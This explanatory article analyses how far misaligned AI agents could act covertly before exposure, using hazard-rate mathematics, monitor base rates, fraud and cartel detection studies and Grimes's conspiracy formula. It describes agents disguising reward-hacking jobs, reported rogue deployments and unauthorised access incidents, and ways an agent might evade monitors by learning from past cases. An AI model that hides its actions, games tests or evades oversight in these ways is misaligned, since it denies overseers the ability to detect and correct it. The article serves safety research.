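# Limits on large-scale covert action by a misaligned AI system

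## What covert action is and what limits it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It acts covertly if it hides what it is doing, or that it is the one doing it, from the people who would stop it. The concern is mainly with agents, which are language models that can run programs, use the internet and hand work to one another for hours or days with little supervision. How much such agents could achieve before anyone noticed depends on their abilities and on how much harder a large operation is to hide than a small one, a difficulty that spies, fraudsters and conspirators have always faced.

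### Why a misaligned system might hide what it does

An AI system can become misaligned without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the field by an international group of experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may set a goal that is only an imperfect proxy for what they want (goal misspecification). Or a system may generalise incorrectly from its training and learn a goal that matched the intended one only in the situations it trained on (goal misgeneralisation).

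Suppose a company runs several hundred agents that write software, and scores them by the share of automatic tests their code passes. Without being assigned to, some of the agents begin running jobs on idle machines in the company's computing cluster to search for code that passes the tests without doing what the tests should check. An engineer who saw this misaligned search under an accurate name would ask about it and probably shut it down, so the agents make it covert by filing the jobs under the name of a routine nightly test.

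The agents in this example don't have to value secrecy for its own sake, because almost any unintended aim is easier to reach without interference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists giving false information, concealing actions and resisting shutdown as ways a misaligned system might keep pursuing its goal. But misalignment doesn't always lead to concealment, since a system may not know that anyone would object, or may have no way to hide. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) therefore uses "scheming" only for misalignment combined with covertness. An agent that openly deletes files against instructions is misaligned but not scheming.

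Developers test their models for such tendencies before and after release. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on the risks of handing AI research over to AI agents, models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising tests. To the extent this is true, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and developers depend more on noticing what agents do in actual use.

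If the agents in the example also started copies of themselves on the idle machines without any human knowing, they would have created a rogue deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR distinguishes starting such a deployment from making it robust against security and monitoring, which it considers much harder. Large groups of agents have already carried out unauthorised operations. METR (2026) established that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way around their isolation from one another, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

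### Hiding the action, hiding the author

*Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument* (Pasquale and Johnson, 2019) distinguishes covert activity, which conceals the actor, from clandestine activity, which conceals the action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) draws the same distinction from American law and military doctrine, and adds that covert action has a visible public impact, unlike the passive gathering of intelligence. The 1953 coup in Iran was covert in this sense, because the fall of the government was public but the CIA's part in it was secret. Recruiting a foreign official as a spy is clandestine, since the recruitment is of little use once the other side knows about it.

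Writers on AI use "covert" both for hiding an action and for hiding who took it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues apply the word to any activity, objective or capability that a system conceals from human oversight. The wider sense fits this subject because a misaligned system could try either kind of concealment. For example, agents in a computing cluster might keep their jobs out of the log or let them appear under an engineer's account.

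The choice between them affects how far an operation can go. An agent that wants to change something in the world can perhaps hide its authorship afterwards, but it cannot easily hide the change. Its authorship may not stay hidden either. According to the Congressional Research Service, former CIA director William Colby once said that one should assume the American role in a covert action will become public at some point. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb and gives no rate, but it treats exposure as a matter of time, as does the mathematics below.

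Exposure has three stages, and each can fail separately. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, attribution is finding out who did it, and response is stopping it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes an incident with ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-backed team was training. Detection worked, because firewall alarms flagged probes of the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Attribution took longer. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an outside break-in, which was a reasonable first guess, and they traced the traffic to the agent's own commands only after matching the times of the alarms against their training logs.

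In ordinary computer security, attribution can often wait, because a company can lock out an intruder without learning who it is. NIST, the American standards institute, divides its Cybersecurity Framework into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and attribution is not one of them. Waiting is less safe with a misaligned AI, because an engineer who cancels suspicious jobs without learning that the company's own agents started them leaves those agents running with their access intact.

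### The chance of staying hidden

The hazard rate, written *h*, is the chance per unit of time that an operation still hidden is exposed. If it is constant, the chance of staying hidden until time *t* is

P(hidden until *t*) = exp(−*ht*)

where exp is the exponential function. To see where this comes from, cut the period into *n* short intervals. In each one the operation runs a risk of about *ht*/*n*, and to stay hidden it has to get through all of them, with probability (1 − *ht*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals shrink, that product approaches exp(−*ht*).

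At a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of remaining hidden for five years is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. At 50% a year, it is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. The average time to exposure is 1/*h*, which is ten years at the lower rate and two at the higher. These rates are continuous, so a hazard rate of 50% a year gives a 39% chance of exposure within the first year, because the rate applies at each moment only to operations still hidden. A flat 50% chance of exposure each calendar year would instead give a 3% chance of remaining hidden for five years.

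In this formula, the chance of staying hidden depends only on the product of *h* and *t*. One year at a hazard rate of 50% carries the same risk of exposure as five years at 10%, and an operation that doubles its hazard rate but finishes in half the time faces the same risk as before. Hazard rates from independent causes add up. Five causes at 10% a year each make a combined rate of 50% a year, which lowers the five-year chance of staying hidden from 61% with one cause to 8%.

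A constant hazard rate is a simplification, because it implies that an operation that has survived for ten years is as likely to be discovered next month as one that began yesterday. In practice the risk may be highest at the start, when the participants make beginners' mistakes, or it may rise as traces accumulate. If the rate varies, the formula still holds with *ht* replaced by the hazard accumulated over the period. Security firms publish a related quantity for computer network intrusions, the dwell time, which is the time from an intruder's first access to its discovery. If the hazard rate is constant and defenders eventually find every intruder, the average dwell time is 1/*h*.

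### What a monitor can and cannot pick out

Whether an action adds to the hazard depends on who or what is watching. A detection threshold is the size of an action above which a given monitor notices it with a stated probability. Suppose that comparing the cluster's electricity bill with its job log reveals a 5% discrepancy nine times out of ten, but hardly ever reveals a 0.5% one. The threshold of this check at 90% probability is then 5%. Another monitor, such as one that reads the code of each job, has a different threshold and measures size differently. The stated probability matters because an action can be likely to be noticed without being certain to be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international agreements on AI, judges that a secret data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s (a model of Nvidia chip) would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule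 one out with full confidence even at that size.

A monitor can miss a covert action, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an innocent case. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. How likely a flagged case is to be covert wrongdoing also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are covert wrongdoing.

Covert jobs are hard to find partly because they are rare. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are covert, a base rate of 0.1%. A good monitor catches nine of the ten, but with a false alarm rate of 1% it also flags about 100 innocent jobs, so only about one in twelve of its 109 alarms is real. The security staff can raise the threshold for flagging a job and miss more of the covert ones, or they can investigate over a hundred alarms every day. A tired analyst who closes alarms unread in effect raises the threshold too,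 whatever the software can do. If 100 of the jobs were covert, the same monitor would flag 90 of them and 99 innocent ones, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

### Scale and exposure

An operation grows in several ways at once, and each of them gives it away through a different mechanism.

Covert action needs participants, and every person or agent who knows of it can reveal it, on purpose or by mistake. Messages between them can also reach the wrong reader. The usual remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each participant only the part of the secret needed for their work. This limits what any one participant can betray, but it makes coordination harder because participants who do not know the plan cannot correct it.

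A covert operation's extra computing jobs also occupy machines, draw power and cost money, and those amounts appear in records kept for other purposes. An operation can stay too small to attract attention in any of these records for a while, but a larger one has to avoid attention in more of them.

Repetition can expose an operation even if each act would pass on its own. One job under a false name looks like a clerical error, but three hundred of them, all at night and from the same group of agents, form a pattern that someone can find. A longer operation also gives every monitor more chances to detect it and has to get through more software updates and audits, so the cumulative risk of exposure grows even when the operation does nothing new. Finally, an operation can be discovered through its effects. If the agents pass their tests with code that does not work, customers will eventually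 complain, and investigators can trace the complaint back to the cluster even if no monitor raised an alarm.

A covert operation has five sources of exposure: its participants, resources, repetition, duration and effects. Reducing one usually increases another. Fewer participants take longer, and smaller actions must be repeated more often. Whether using fewer participants lowers the total risk depends on how fast the hazard rate rises with their number. In an invented example, a project requires 20 agent-years of work, and with *n* agents the hazard rate is 0.1 + 0.001*n*² a year. The first term is a small fixed risk. The second grows with the square of the number of agents, as it might if messages between pairs of agents were the main danger.

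| Agents | Time needed | Hazard rate per year | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 0.104 | 35% |
| 10 | 2 years | 0.2 | 67% |
| 40 | 6 months | 1.7 | 43% |

Ten agents are the safest number. Two take so long that the fixed risk builds up, and forty are too conspicuous. If the second risk grew only in proportion to the number of agents, each agent-year would carry the same amount of it however many agents worked at once, so the fastest operation would always be the safest and there would be no optimal number. The result therefore depends heavily on how risk actually grows with scale, which is an empirical question.

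### Why the evidence comes from human history

Few covert operations by AI systems are on record, all of them recent. The human record is much longer, with centuries of conspiracies, frauds, spying and, lately, network intrusions, many with known dates and numbers of participants. Some of what exposed these operations would also expose an AI's. For example, an electricity meter records consumption whether a person or an AI is using the power.

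The closest human parallel is the insider. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". An AI agent inside a company, like an employee, already has legitimate access and doesn't need to break in. Martin and Mercer think experience with personnel security can guide thinking about AI insiders, but they warn that humans and AI systems differ so much that comparisons are dangerous, and that the evidence on both kinds of insider is flimsy. The human record is also skewed because it leaves out operations that were never discovered.

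Covert action by an AI could be harder to detect than covert action by people in some ways and easier in others. Human secrets often come out through remorse, a quarrel over money or a careless boast, and it is far from clear that copies of one model would give secrets away for the same reasons. Martin and Mercer add that an AI insider would work faster than a human and might have learned from every known insider case in its training data. It may also leave fainter physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which deals with secret projects run by people, finds AI research harder to detect than its historical analogues because only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint. However, a company can log every command its agents issue, and developers can monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which no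 employer has been able to do with its staff. This monitoring is imperfect, since training that penalises bad behaviour can also teach a model to write reasoning that evades the monitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Historians measure how long a conspiracy lasts in years, but that unit may not suit AI agents, which can do months of human work in days. If exposure comes mostly from outside events on a fixed schedule, such as an annual audit, speed protects the agents because they can do more before the next one. If it comes mostly from the agents' own actions, each of which leaves a log entry, an agent that works a hundred times faster also accumulates risk of exposure a hundred times faster.

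## How much hidden wrongdoing is ever found

The hazard rates used so far were invented. Real ones have to come from operations that somebody exposed, which leaves out those that nobody ever found. Economists who study accounting fraud and price fixing by companies have faced the same gap, and they have worked out indirect ways to estimate how many cases stay hidden.

### What the record leaves out

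A cartel is a group of firms that agree on prices, usually in secret, instead of competing. Suppose a competition authority uncovers ten cartels one year and fifteen the next. Ormosi (2011) notes in *A tip of the iceberg?* that the authority may have become better at finding cartels, or firms may have become less afraid of forming them. The authority can't tell which from the number of exposed cases alone, because that number is the total number of cartels multiplied by the share that comes to light, and it doesn't know either figure.

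The durations of exposed cases can also be misleading. Suppose half of all covert operations are careless, with a hazard rate of 30% a year, and the other half are careful, with a hazard rate of 3%. Within five years, 78% of the careless operations come to light but only 14% of the careful ones, so careless operations make up 85% of the exposed cases. The operations still hidden are mostly careful. The average hazard rate among hidden operations has fallen from 16.5% to about 9%, although no single operation's rate has changed.

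### The companies that Arthur Andersen audited

One way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected is to study companies that suddenly came under closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen as their auditor in 2001, and they all had to find a new one when it collapsed after the Enron scandal broke late that year. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were searching for the next Enron. Nobody had expected the collapse, so no company could have adjusted its earlier frauds to prepare for it.

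Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They then calculated

detection share = rate of exposed fraud in the other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud in former Andersen clients

This method works only if fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. In that case, the rate of fraud found among those clients is the true rate, and the rate found at the other companies shows how much of it ordinary scrutiny detects.

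Leaving out clerical errors, there were 168 restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The published ratio implies that about 51 came from the former Andersen clients (14.4% of those clients) and 117 from the other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection share of 0.34. The share was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected (21 cases), 0.47 for securities fraud overall (63 cases), and 0.52 for enforcement releases (59 cases) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

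Dyck and colleagues think the extra scrutiny probably did less to expose frauds in the last two categories, though those frauds could instead be easier to find. A new auditor checks the accounts and would be unlikely to discover that the auction house Sotheby's was fixing prices with its rival Christie's and had not told its shareholders. The SEC had little to gain from cases connected with an auditor that no longer existed. Their best estimate therefore pools only restatements and auditor-detected fraud, which gives a detection share of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

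Even one third is probably too high an estimate of the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny finds. It is that share divided by the share that the extra scrutiny found, so it equals the detection share only if the extra scrutiny found every fraud. If the extra scrutiny found only 80% of frauds, the detection share falls to 27% and the hidden share rises from 67% to 73%. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen. Some of their frauds came to light that would have stayed hidden in a normal year, which makes ordinary detection look better than it is. For both reasons, two thirds is a lower bound on the hidden share.

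If the first assumption were false, the effect would be the opposite. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, the true detection share would be about 50%. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of these measures count exposed cases, so they could miss frauds that a lax auditor had let through, but the other four are warning scores calculated from the companies' own accounts. They also checked 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded. If Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest, their rate of exposed fraud should still have been higher in those years, but it was statistically indistinguishable from that of other companies.

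Of the four estimates, the one for restatements should get most of the weight, because it stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region is removed. The 0.29 for auditor-detected fraud is based on about seven cases among the former Andersen clients. When Dyck and colleagues leave out communications and transport companies, it rises to 0.59, and they can no longer rule out that ordinary scrutiny finds everything.

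In an average year, about 3.4% of large American companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any court could rule on intent. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a case. Dyck and colleagues cite Zakolyukina's rival model of accounting manipulation, in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected.

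A fraud also counts as exposed in the data only if somebody acted on it. The SEC received six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff and failed to act on them. Some of the frauds counted as hidden may therefore have been noticed but not stopped.

### What the lifetimes of cartels reveal

Events like the fall of Andersen are rare, and most estimates for cartels rely on how long the exposed ones lasted. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the durations of 184 cartels that the American authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. Their model has a constant hazard rate *h*, so the average lifetime is 1/*h*, and a typical lifetime of six or seven years implies a rate of about 15% a year. They put the chance that the authorities catch a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year at 13% to 17% at most.

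Later studies applied the same method in Europe and got similar results. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used the cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969 to estimate a detection probability of 12.9% to 13.3% a year. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) estimated 10.7% for Spain in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*.

These figures are upper bounds because a cartel can also end without anyone catching it. Members cheat on one another, or the market changes and the agreement stops paying. The method treats every ending as a discovery. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, set out the problem with a simple model. Each year an active cartel collapses with probability *k*, and the authorities discover it with probability *q*. It survives the year with probability

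*s* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*)

The durations of discovered cartels reveal *s* but not *k* or *q*. If the authorities are as likely to discover a cartel that has just collapsed as one that is still active, the share of cartels they ever discover is *q*/(1 − *s*). Suppose a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year. The authorities eventually discover every cartel if *q* is also 17%, half of them if it is 8.5%, and a tenth if it is 1.7%. The discovered cartels would have the same durations in all three cases.

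People have often misread the estimates for this reason. Harrington and Wei cite a legal scholar who took the 13% to 17% to mean that the authorities detect only that share of American cartels, and a brief to a federal appeals court that used such studies to argue that more than two thirds of conspiracies escape. Harrington admits that he had also treated the 15% as the chance of discovery. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between countries. One study of more than 200 cartels in developing countries found a rate of 24% a year, which could mean that their authorities are more effective or that their cartels fall apart sooner.

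Legal cartels have no reason to fear discovery, so they might help show how often illegal cartels end because they are discovered rather than because they collapse on their own. According to a study that Harrington and Wei cite, legal manufacturing cartels in Finland ended at a rate of only about 4% a year between 1951 and 1990. If illegal cartels collapsed on their own just as rarely, discovery would account for most of the 17% that end each year. But illegal cartels have to coordinate in secret, which presumably makes them more fragile, so this is weak evidence for a high rate of discovery.

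Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels last about as long as the others. They do if all cartels have the same *k* and *q*, because every surviving cartel then has the same chance of entering the record each year. Some economists had assumed that discovered cartels must be shorter-lived, because discovery cuts them off, and others that they must be longer-lived, because very short cartels vanish before anyone notices. The bias comes from differences between cartels. If some are easier to discover, they end sooner and are overrepresented in the record, as the careless operations were in the earlier example, so the record understates how long cartels last. If some are more likely to collapse, they tend to disappear before anyone finds them, so the record overstates how long cartels last.

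Harrington and Wei fitted the model to 224 discovered cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They concluded that the bias was modest. The record might understate the average duration by as much as 15% or overstate it by as much as 10%. After correcting for this, they estimated a 17% chance each year that a cartel ends, whether by collapse or discovery.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the result depends on how the model assumes cartels vary. In the model, *k* and *q* vary smoothly around an average. It rules out distributions in which a noticeable number of cartels have almost no chance of either collapsing or being found, since the average lifetime would then be infinite. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but it leaves out the possibility of a small, separate group of very stable and very careful cartels, which would barely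 appear in the data.

### Capture and recapture

Ormosi borrowed a different approach from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the 50 fish in a later catch are marked, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the lake holds about 500. The calculation assumes that no fish arrive or leave between the two catches and that all are equally easy to catch.

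Firms do arrive and leave, so Ormosi used a version of the method for changing populations. He treated each year of cartel enforcement by the European Commission as one catch, and a firm's first exposure as its mark. His data cover 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders. Each firm's record has a one for every year in which an investigation caught it and a zero for every other year. The chemical company Akzo, for example, has a one for each year from 1997 to 2002 except 2001. The Commission missed it that year, although its capture in 2002 showed that it could still be caught. Gaps like this make it possible to estimate how often the authorities miss a firm.

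Let *p* be the chance that the Commission catches a catchable firm in a given year, and let *r* be the chance that the firm remains catchable until the next year. Consider a firm with the history 1, 0, 1, 0. After its first capture it remained catchable but escaped for a year, which has probability *r*(1 − *p*). It remained catchable again and the Commission caught it, with probability *rp*. In the last year it had either stopped being catchable, with probability 1 − *r*, or was still catchable and escaped, with probability *r*(1 − *p*). The probability of the whole history, given the first capture, is

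*r*(1 − *p*) × *rp* × [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)]

Ormosi wrote such an expression for every history and found the values of *p* and *r* that make the whole set of histories most likely. In the best-fitting version, *p* could differ from year to year, and *r* had one value for the year just after a capture and another for all other years.

The estimated chance of capture was below 20% in most years. The yearly estimates vary widely, from zero in several years to 43% in 1992 (confidence interval 25% to 64%). According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, the version Ormosi published in 2014, with data up to 2009, mostly gives estimates between 10% and 20%.

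This estimate, too, is an upper bound. It includes only firms that the Commission has caught at least once, and firms that never get caught are presumably harder to catch. Ormosi also counts a large company as caught when investigators expose any one of its divisions, which makes the chance of being caught look higher than it is for a single cartel.

Ormosi treats a yearly detection rate as a share of the total when he says that the authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels. At 15% a year, a firm that remains open to detection for five years has a 56% chance of being caught. The true share may still be low because of firms that were never caught, but the method has no information about them. Davies and Ormosi later used a simulation to estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, which would mean that detected cartels cause at most a third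 of the harm. This is close to the figure for corporate fraud, but it measures harm instead of cases and depends on the simulation's assumptions.

In the year after a capture, only 29% of firms remained catchable, compared with 88% in other years. The other 71% had gone out of business, given up price fixing or become better at hiding it, and the data don't show which. Ormosi sees some benefit even if they were hiding, because better concealment takes effort and makes a cartel harder to keep together. That may be true of firms that have to meet and bargain in secret, but it is less clear for copies of one AI model, which may need much less bargaining to agree on a plan.

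### The estimates side by side

The studies measure different things. The one-third figure is the share of all frauds in a population that are detected, whereas the 15% figure is the chance that a cartel is detected in a given year.

| Domain and study | What was measured | Estimate | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in large US companies (Dyck and colleagues) | Share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny finds | 33% (24–45%) | Too high: the extra scrutiny missed some frauds |
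| US cartels (Bryant and Eckard) | Yearly chance of getting caught | 13–17% | Too high: counts collapses as discoveries |
| EU cartels (Combe and colleagues) | Same | 12.9–13.3% | Same |
| Spanish cartels (García-Verdugo and colleagues) | Same | 10.7% | Same |
| US cartels (Harrington and Wei) | Yearly chance of ending for any reason | 17% | Roughly unbiased for endings, too high for discovery |
| Firms in EU cartels (Ormosi) | Yearly chance of capture | Mostly under 20% | Too high: leaves out firms never caught |

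All of these estimates are more likely to overstate detection than understate it. Corporate fraud is the only case in the table with a usable estimate of the hidden share. For cartels, the yearly rates are compatible with almost any hidden share, from a few per cent to nearly all.

### An agent that has studied past failures

An AI developer that has found no covert operations among its agents should not conclude that there are none. If the agents had run five operations and the developer had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting each, as with corporate fraud, the chance of missing all five would be (2/3)⁵, or 13%. But copies of one model may well hide in the same way, in which case a monitor that misses one operation misses them all, and the chance of finding nothing stays near two thirds however many operations there are. The one-third rate is only an illustration, because auditing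 a company's accounts has little in common with monitoring agents whose every command can be logged.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so the searches looked for harmful actions, whether or not the model had hidden them. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, and a fourth incident was found in it in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and this found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

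The fish calculation would put the total at four, with none left to find, because the second search found every incident that the first had. But the calculation is valid only if the two searches are independent. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it designed the second search. Both searches also relied on AI models to recognise incidents, so both could have missed anything that such models tend to overlook. The second search is still good evidence that the first had not missed many incidents of the same kind.

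Kinds of wrongdoing that nobody is looking for are harder to measure. Until 2005, outsiders did not realize that companies were backdating stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Dyck and colleagues cite a later study which found that, between 1996 and 2005, 12% of listed American companies had granted options to executives or directors on the day of the month with the lowest price. Some of these grants probably fell on that day by chance, but companies that did backdate ran little risk of being caught until someone thought to check the dates.

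Monitoring of AI agents has a similar weakness. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports that most monitoring checks for types of misbehaviour that someone has named in advance. The paper proposes instead comparing groups of runs, such as those of two models on the same task, and having people review whatever is distinctive about one group. This could expose misbehaviour that no one had thought of, but probably not misbehaviour common to both groups, just as the Andersen comparison would have shown nothing if the scandal had brought equal scrutiny to every company.

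Martin and Mercer point out that an AI insider might have learned from every known case. Such an agent could presumably avoid the mistakes that exposed many of the operations in these data, which would place it among the careful operations, for which there is the least data. None of the rates in the table can be applied to it directly, but its hazard rate would probably be lower than the averages if its monitors were no better than those in the studies.

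However, the agent would be learning from the same skewed record. Case files describe how people got caught, and much less often how others got away with it. If most exposed fraudsters kept incriminating emails, for example, the agent might conclude that it should avoid written messages. But perhaps most undiscovered fraudsters kept such emails too, and faced a different danger that they happened to escape. The agent has no more access to the hidden cases than the economists do, so it cannot estimate its own hazard rate with any confidence.

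Whether uncertainty about detection restrains a misaligned AI system depends on what the system stands to lose. Enforcement does seem to restrain firms. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used legal cartels to estimate what firms would do without enforcement, and concluded that enforcement prevents about two thirds of all potential harm from cartels, and at least half. But those firms feared fines, and an AI system that expects developers to replace it soon anyway may have less reason to wait.

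Past cases also reflect the monitoring in place at the time. The frauds at Andersen's clients were designed to get past Andersen, and it had not caught them. When others began to examine those companies, restatements came to light at about three times the rate at other companies. An agent that has learned to evade the monitoring described in its training data could be caught in the same way if its developer has since changed that monitoring.

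## How the risk of exposure grows with the number of participants

A secret that a thousand people share ought to be harder to keep than one that ten share. How much harder depends on how often people talk and whether anyone acts on what they say. The rates for cartels and frauds don't account for how many people knew the secret.

### Grimes's formula

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from a physicist who wanted to know whether a plot as large as a faked moon landing could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed the formula

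*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Here *L*(*t*) is the chance that the secret has come out by year *t*, *N* is the number of participants, and *p* is the chance that a given participant exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Each participant gets through the year without exposing the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the whole group does so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this chance as the hazard rate, leaving out discovery by outsiders and assuming that one leak is enough to end the conspiracy.

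Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. The third was a scandal over unsound forensic methods at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, so the hazard rate multiplied by the time had to be at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). PRISM lasted six years, so its hazard rate was about 11.6% a year. Dividing this by 30,000 people gives a *p* of about four in a million.

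| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The choice matters a great deal, as the chance of exposure within ten years shows:

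| Participants | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 250 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A secret shared by a thousand people is fairly safe at the lower rate but almost certain to be exposed at the higher one. Grimes calculates from the lower rate that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, and at most 125 for a century.

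For groups of this size, the hazard rate is almost exactly *pN*, so it grows in proportion to the number of participants. A smaller operation is therefore no safer if it takes proportionally longer. The formula leaves out the messages that participants send one another, which could make the risk grow faster than the number of participants.

### Problems with the estimates

The headcounts are mostly guesses. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, and Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers because they make *p* smaller, which favours the conspirators. This is consistent as long as the formula is also applied to whole institutions, as Grimes did when he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965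 as party to the moon hoax. But the smaller *p* is misleading for a group in which everyone knows the secret. If 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, *p* was about 400 in a million, a hundred times the published estimate.

The FBI case is even more uncertain. Grimes counts the six years from 1992, when the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the problems, to 1998. Grimes calculates that counting from the laboratory's opening in 1932 would lower *p* to about 21 in a million. Counting only the 28 analysts who examined hair, over the same six years, would raise it to about 4,400 in a million. The same scandal is therefore compatible with values of *p* that differ by a factor of about 200.

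The three cases also provide no evidence that larger conspiracies are exposed sooner. Grimes calculates each case's hazard rate only from how long the secret lasted, then divides it by the number of participants to get *p*. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years, so their estimates of *p* differ by a factor of sixty only because Grimes counts sixty times as many people for PRISM. Grimes assumes that risk grows with the number of participants, which is reasonable, but three cases chosen for other reasons can't test that assumption.

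All three secrets came out, which raises the same problem as with cartels and frauds. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many similar secrets are still being kept, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this could make *p* too high but expects the generous headcounts to lower it by more. That may be right, but the size of both errors is unknown.

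Hagen also questions who counts as a participant. Drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, he points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had conspired to keep them. Whitehurst reported misconduct he had taken no part in, and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, learned of it through his job at the Public Health Service. In such cases, *N* should be the number of people in a position to find out, which is even harder to estimate than the number of conspirators.

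One leak is not always enough to prompt a response. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm before Snowden did. According to Hagen, these warnings had little effect, and Snowden differed in having documents to prove his claims. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded, and the Tuskegee researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals all along. In these cases, detection came years before any response. A better formula would multiply the chance that a participant talks by the chance that somebody with the power to act believes them.

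Grimes's formula is wrong for very large groups because it uses 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ as a yearly hazard rate. That expression is a probability, so it can never exceed one, although a rate can. The hazard rate therefore stays below one a year however many people take part, and a secret shared by all of humanity would still have a 5% chance of lasting three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks instead, which raises the ceiling to one a week. A plot among 886,640 drug company employees then has a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks, compared with just over three years under the yearly formula. Using *pN* as the hazard rate corrects the error and barely changes the results for groups of a few thousand.

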